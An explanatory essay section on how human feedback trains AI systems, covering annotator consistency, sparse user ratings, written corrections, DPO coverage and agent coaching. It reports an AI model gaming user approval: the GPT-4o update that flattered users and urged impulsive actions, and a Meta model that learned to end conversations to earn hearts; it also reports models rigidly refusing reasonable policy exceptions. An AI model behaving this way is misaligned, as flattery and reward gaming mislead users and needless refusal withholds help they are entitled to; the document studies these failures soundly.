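An annotator's answer can change for reasons other than a new definition. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and some of the labels marked a passage as annoying. The researchers secretly repeated 80 items. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other 67. The first moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, and the second moved two in and none out. These changes look like noise. But the second annotator also used "annoying" more often in a batch labelled on a later day. Their standard could have shifted by an amount that 80 repeats were too few to detect.

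People may also get better at labelling with practice. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their labels for each technique. They were more consistent about techniques with clear signs, such as flattery (74.5%), than about the vaguer "liking" (40.8%).

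The later labels were slightly more useful for training. A language model given 30 examples with later labels produced answers that overlapped with the annotators' labels on other dialogues by 0.536 out of 1, compared with 0.521 for the earlier labels. Markiewicz and colleagues read this as a sign of growing competence. However, the annotators had a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first 30 dialogues. The later labels and the test labels both came after that session, so they might agree better for that reason alone. In interviews, annotators said the boundaries between techniques had become clearer with practice, but they couldn't fully explain some of the changes they noticed in their answers.

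Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could not be confidently distinguished from noise. The importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so their priorities seem to have been fairly stable.

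This can mislead people who train a system on one round of ratings. Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first round and used it to choose new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points in the meantime, and correcting for that gain left no improvement. Both changes are small and uncertain, so the fitting may still have helped, but the result shows why researchers should include some unchanged cases when they measure progress.

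### When one answer is enough

A teacher who already knows the answer only needs someone to raise the case. One label or demonstration may then be enough, as it would be for the lid. If the teacher hasn't decided, asking about the case still helps because it forces a decision, but that first answer may change later.

Very different patterns of labeling could produce the average of 81.7% in the web page test. If each label had a 10% chance of differing from the person's usual answer, two labels for the same page would disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The disagreement rate would be about the same if people had firm answers for 63% of the pages and labeled the other 37% at random, since two random labels disagree half the time. Neither model accounts for the one-sided shifts that six of the experts showed. Still, if people hesitate mostly near the boundary, the labels that matter most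 for placing it could be much less reliable than the average.

Asking again later would help tell these situations apart, especially if the agent mixes the doubtful case with a few the teacher has already settled. If the teacher gives the same answer after a few weeks, the teacher probably just left the case out of the lesson. If only the doubtful answer changes, the teacher probably hadn't decided it. If the settled answers change too, the teacher may be careless or have adopted a new standard. Repeating the question within the same hour is less informative, because the teacher may remember the first answer and stick to it.

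Suppose an expense agent asks an office manager about a 55-euro claim with a missing receipt. The manager approves it to save time, then a month later, with ten such claims on the desk, decides to reject them all. The manager meant the first approval, and the agent had no reason to doubt it. A learner that discards every rule conflicting with a label would already have discarded the rule the manager now wants, and a method that gives extra weight to rare cases would have given the approval even more influence. The agent would do better to keep claims with missing receipts in a separate group and treat the first answer as provisional, so the manager can change the decision for all of them at once.

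## Language models in use: what users' ratings, prompts and corrections cover

The expense agent asked the manager about the missing receipt, but most chatbot users don't get such questions. They can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or type a complaint as their next message. Developers can train later versions on these ratings and complaints, so a case that nobody rates or complains about may stay uncorrected for everyone.

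### How often people give feedback

Most answers never get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed a thumbs button in about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), and the researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages, as Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that visitors to a public website that uses AI to review research papers voted on about 2.5% of the comments. The rate was higher for BlenderBot, an older research chatbot whose users rated nearly 5% of its messages in 2022, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*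 (2023).

When users rate only 0.6% of exchanges, rare cases are likely to go unrated. A case that arises once in 1,000 exchanges would come up about 36 times in the Google data, but its expected number of ratings is only 0.2, and there is about a four in five chance that nobody would rate it. This assumes that people rate rare cases as often as common ones, though they may well rate a spectacular failure more often and can't rate one they don't notice.

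People also seem to skip the cases they have mixed feelings about. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. The ratings cluster at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly give feedback after a very good or very bad experience. A rating for a whole conversation also doesn't show which step led to it.

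Ratings aren't always this scarce. In a trial of an AI agent for clinical genetics, 11 participants submitted 96 feedback reports over 111 conversations, a rate of 86%, according to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026). The true response rate may have been higher, because the trial collected feedback for each completed analysis, and one analysis could take several conversations. Trial participants have more reason to fill in a form than someone who wants a quick answer, but 86% is still far above 0.6%.

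Users give written feedback more often than ratings, but how often depends on what counts as feedback. Several groups have analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. *WildFeedback* (2024) counts expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes rephrasing a request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify every user message, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used hand labels for 34 conversations.

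| Analysis | Share that contains feedback |
|---|---|
| *WildFeedback* | 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange |
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback* | 48.5% of 1,000 such conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | 27.8% of all user messages |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 of 34 second messages |

The higher figures include messages such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot. The user may be complaining about the first plot, or may have thought of the label only after seeing it.

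In written messages, users complain more than they praise. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of messages as new attempts with feedback and only 1.25% as praise. Button ratings are at least slightly more positive than negative, as visitors to the paper-review website gave 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes. A developer who trains only on button presses may therefore have too few negative examples, and one who trains only on written messages will have too few positive ones.

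A complaint can also be too vague to use. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is probably the hardest to remove, because someone who can't check an answer can't correct it. They then built an interface to help users with each barrier and tested it on 20 people, who gave better and more frequent feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. So the interface accounts for some of the lack of good feedback here, as it did in AI2T.

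### What a written correction is worth

Liu and colleagues doubt that complaints are a reliable training signal. They had a stronger model write replacements for answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint. An automatic scorer that wasn't shown the complaint rated the version based on it higher in only 19% of comparisons. When the scorer was shown the complaint, the share rose to 48%, still no better than a tie. Training on the complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

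Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the scorer is at fault. They also had models revise answers with and without the user's complaint, but checked whether the revision fixed the specific problem:

| Model that revised the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% |
| Small | 26% | 53% |

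In cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong language model asked which answer was better overall chose the large model's fixed version 34% of the time.

A further test, using answers with planted errors, suggests why. The large model judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. It chose correctly in 88% of pairs when it could also repair the error unaided, and in 72% when it needed feedback to repair it. If this holds more widely, automatic judges will tend to undervalue human corrections where those corrections help most.

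The fix rates for real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Complaints also helped on the planted errors, where the model and the human checkers agreed much more often, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is unclear.

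Jin and colleagues then trained models with such feedback. In one test, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that test were simulated and always knew which step of the solution was wrong, whereas real users have to find the mistake first.

### The GPT-4o update

Users can also approve of behaviour that a developer doesn't want. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

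According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used to score the model's answers during training. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

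The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The main fault in training seems to have been that some users approved of the model's flattering answers, not that their feedback left out a case. More ratings of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

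Missing cases played a larger part in the testing. A holdout set that included angry people, or people seeking support for a rash decision, might have exposed the problem before release. OpenAI acknowledges that it hadn't focused much on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so readers can't tell from it how much each cause contributed.

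Han and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment at Meta. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted Love reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with the most weight received 28% more Love reactions than the version that gave them no weight. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began to end conversations for no reason. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

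People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Those hearts weren't mistakes, but the training data probably lacked examples of users disliking a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, because the earlier model would rarely have said goodbye at that point. Training also counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which seldom receive hearts.

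A case can be both rare and wrongly rewarded by users' ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The users who chose to rate may not be typical, so this doesn't show what most users would think. But a developer who collected more ratings to cover these rare conversations could encourage them.

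### Answers the model never gave

Ratings and comparisons also can't cover an answer that isn't among the choices. Developers often build preference data from a model's own attempts. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes a research agent that makes several attempts at each task. Another model scores the attempts, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst, giving four comparisons. If all the attempts leave out the same thing, no pair contains an answer that includes it.

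Suppose the expense agent can pay a claim, reject it or ask the manager. In its attempts at claims without receipts, it always pays or rejects, and people prefer rejection. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used way to learn from such pairs, minimises

−log σ(*β* log[*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻)]).

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, *π* is the probability that the new model gives an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability under the starting model. The number *β* controls the strength of the training, and σ turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1. Asking the manager appears nowhere in the formula. These two models therefore fit the data equally well:

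| Model | Rejects | Pays | Asks the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Both reject twice as often as they pay, and the data determine only that ratio. A real language model doesn't learn each answer separately, so training on two answers also changes the chance of the third. That chance may move in the right direction, but the data include no comparison that would show whether it does.

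Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state how much coverage such methods need. Their *global coverage* condition requires a finite number *C* such that

*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ≤ *C*

for every request *x*, every answer *y* and every model *π* under consideration. In this analysis the starting model also produces the answers that people compare, so the condition limits how much more common any answer can become than it was in the data.

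For example, suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data, and the learned scores are off by 1 for that kind and correct for the rest. The average error in the data is only 0.001. If the new model gives that kind of answer 20% of the time, the ratio is 200 and the average error rises to 0.2. If the starting model never gives that kind of answer, no finite *C* exists, and collecting more comparisons from that model won't help.

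Song and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which learn only from a fixed set of comparisons, need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best model. Methods that first learn a reward model and then sample new answers during training need only local coverage, which applies to models close to the starting one. These methods can measure how far the model has drifted and penalise further drift. The penalty guards against strange answers, but it also discourages useful answers that the starting model would almost never give.

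The same paper compares DPO with a method called HyPO. Both learn from the same fixed comparisons, but HyPO also samples new answers from the model during training to limit how far it drifts from its starting point. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries more often, and the model drifted less. HyPO also did better on general chat benchmarks. Nobody rated the new samples, so the improvement comes from limiting drift rather than from human judgements about new cases.

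*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO doesn't depend on how the answers were generated. A person or another model could therefore write the missing answer, "ask the manager", and include it in a pair. But someone has to notice the omission first, as with the addition agent's missing steps.

### Letting the model ask

People who write instructions for a model have a similar problem, because they must foresee the exceptions. Li and colleagues tested this with 388 people and GPT-4. Participants either wrote a short description of what they wanted, labelled existing examples or answered the model's questions for up to five minutes. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases.

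One task was to decide which email addresses a website should accept. Written descriptions made the model's predictions slightly worse than no information, although the difference may be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" during the test. The only method that clearly beat having no information was to have the model invent unusual addresses and ask whether each should be allowed.

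Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every comparison across the three tasks, which also included recommending articles and judging when it is ethical to steal bread, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The questions didn't seem to change people's minds, since those who had answered them made much the same decisions afterwards as those who had written descriptions.

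The experiment is weak evidence of how many cases the questions still miss, because the researchers wrote the test cases for two of the three tasks themselves. The model generates its questions from general knowledge, so they can cover email addresses that contain a plus sign, but they are less likely to cover one particular supplier that sends its invoices without order numbers.

### Coaching an agent

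Someone who watches an agent work can correct mistakes that no one foresaw. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) coached a language-model agent this way on ToolQA, a set of questions that require searching databases and documents, and OfficeBench, a set of office jobs that involve email, calendars and spreadsheets. The coaches read failed attempts, described each kind of mistake and wrote a hint to prevent it. A language model searched the other attempts for the same mistake, and the agent redid the faulty steps with the hint in view. Training then taught the agent to act the same way without the hint.

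The first round of training used general instructions, and the next two used hints about specific mistakes:

| Round | ToolQA: faulty situations found | ToolQA: success after training | OfficeBench: faulty situations found | OfficeBench: success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 91.8% | – | 82.8% |
| 2 | 99 | 95.7% | 66 | 87.3% |
| 3 | 68 | 97.9% | 30 | 90.3% |

As expected, the coaches had fewer mistakes to correct as the agent improved. The counts from different rounds aren't fully comparable, because the coaches looked for somewhat different mistakes in each one. By the third round of ToolQA, the researchers also noticed that the remaining mistakes came disproportionately from certain types of task. Training on these mistakes alone could have made the agent worse at other types of task.

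They therefore balanced the training data to represent different tasks and mistakes well. Robotics researchers often give scarce corrections more weight, but here the coaches added ordinary work. In the last OfficeBench round, the training set had 80 corrected steps and 278 steps from complete attempts. Balancing itself raised average success modestly, by 1.4 percentage points on ToolQA and 1.5 on OfficeBench.

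The coaching took only 32 hints and about ten hours of human work for ToolQA, and 24 hints and just under eight hours for OfficeBench. One hint could correct every instance of a mistake, whereas a click on "No" corrects one step. But the coaches were AI researchers, and they had the right answers to the training tasks, so a program could pick out the failures for them. An office manager doesn't have those answers, so if the expense agent pays a claim that it should have queried, the attempt looks like a success and nobody reads it.

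Hints also carried over better to some new kinds of work than to others. In another experiment, the researchers trained the agent on two types of database and tested it on others. The trained agent averaged 76.7% success on questions about Airbnb listings, compared with 50.3% for the untrained agent. On flight data it averaged 46.1%, slightly below the untrained agent's 49.4%. The researchers suggest that the agent needs specific experience with flight numbers and delay calculations.

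An agent that learns from a screen recording, as Claude now can, has less information to learn from, because a recording of successful work contains no failed attempts. Liao's desktop recordings had to pass a check for completeness and success, so they can't show how often ordinary users leave out an exception. To measure that, researchers would need all the recordings, including any that failed the check, and a list of the exceptions that come up in each person's actual job.

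### What a pretrained model already knows

People may not need to teach a language model all these cases. It was trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic, so it doesn't need the example 457 + 345 to learn when to carry. It has also learned that receipts get lost, that some customers have no postcode and that February sometimes has 29 days. For rules that are the same everywhere, this training could replace many of the examples that teachers forget.

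Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the large model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaints. The request to improve an answer may have helped, because it implied that something was wrong. An agent at work usually has to notice problems without such a hint.

More importantly, the researchers had already removed complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of complaints as applying to everyone who made the same request, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. If the large model can fix 70% of those complaints, general knowledge is enough to fix about 34 in every 100. The model might also fix some of the personal ones, but this experiment didn't test that.

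A model can also know that exceptions exist and still fail to make them. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that standard language models overwhelmingly refused to depart from a stated policy in cases where people would have made an exception. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), a follow-up, notes that prompting the models to reason step by step had helped only marginally. Further training on human judgements helped more. For OpenAI's models, 50 examples were enough if they included the reasons for each decision, and models trained on full explanations also did better in situations unlike the training examples.

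Newer models may be more flexible, but users don't always want flexibility. One manager might want an agent to pay a claim that is a few cents over the limit, while another has good reasons to refuse. A model learns from the examples with explanations how people typically make exceptions, but a firm's policy may differ from what is typical.

People differ a lot even on ordinary matters. Jin and colleagues found that 50% of 5,000 WildChat users wanted full answers with plenty of background, while 36% wanted concise ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, the average disagreement on a question was about the same as in a 77-to-23 split. If a model had no information about the individual user and predicted the majority answer to a question with that split, it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. It could still use information about where people disagree to choose which questions to ask.
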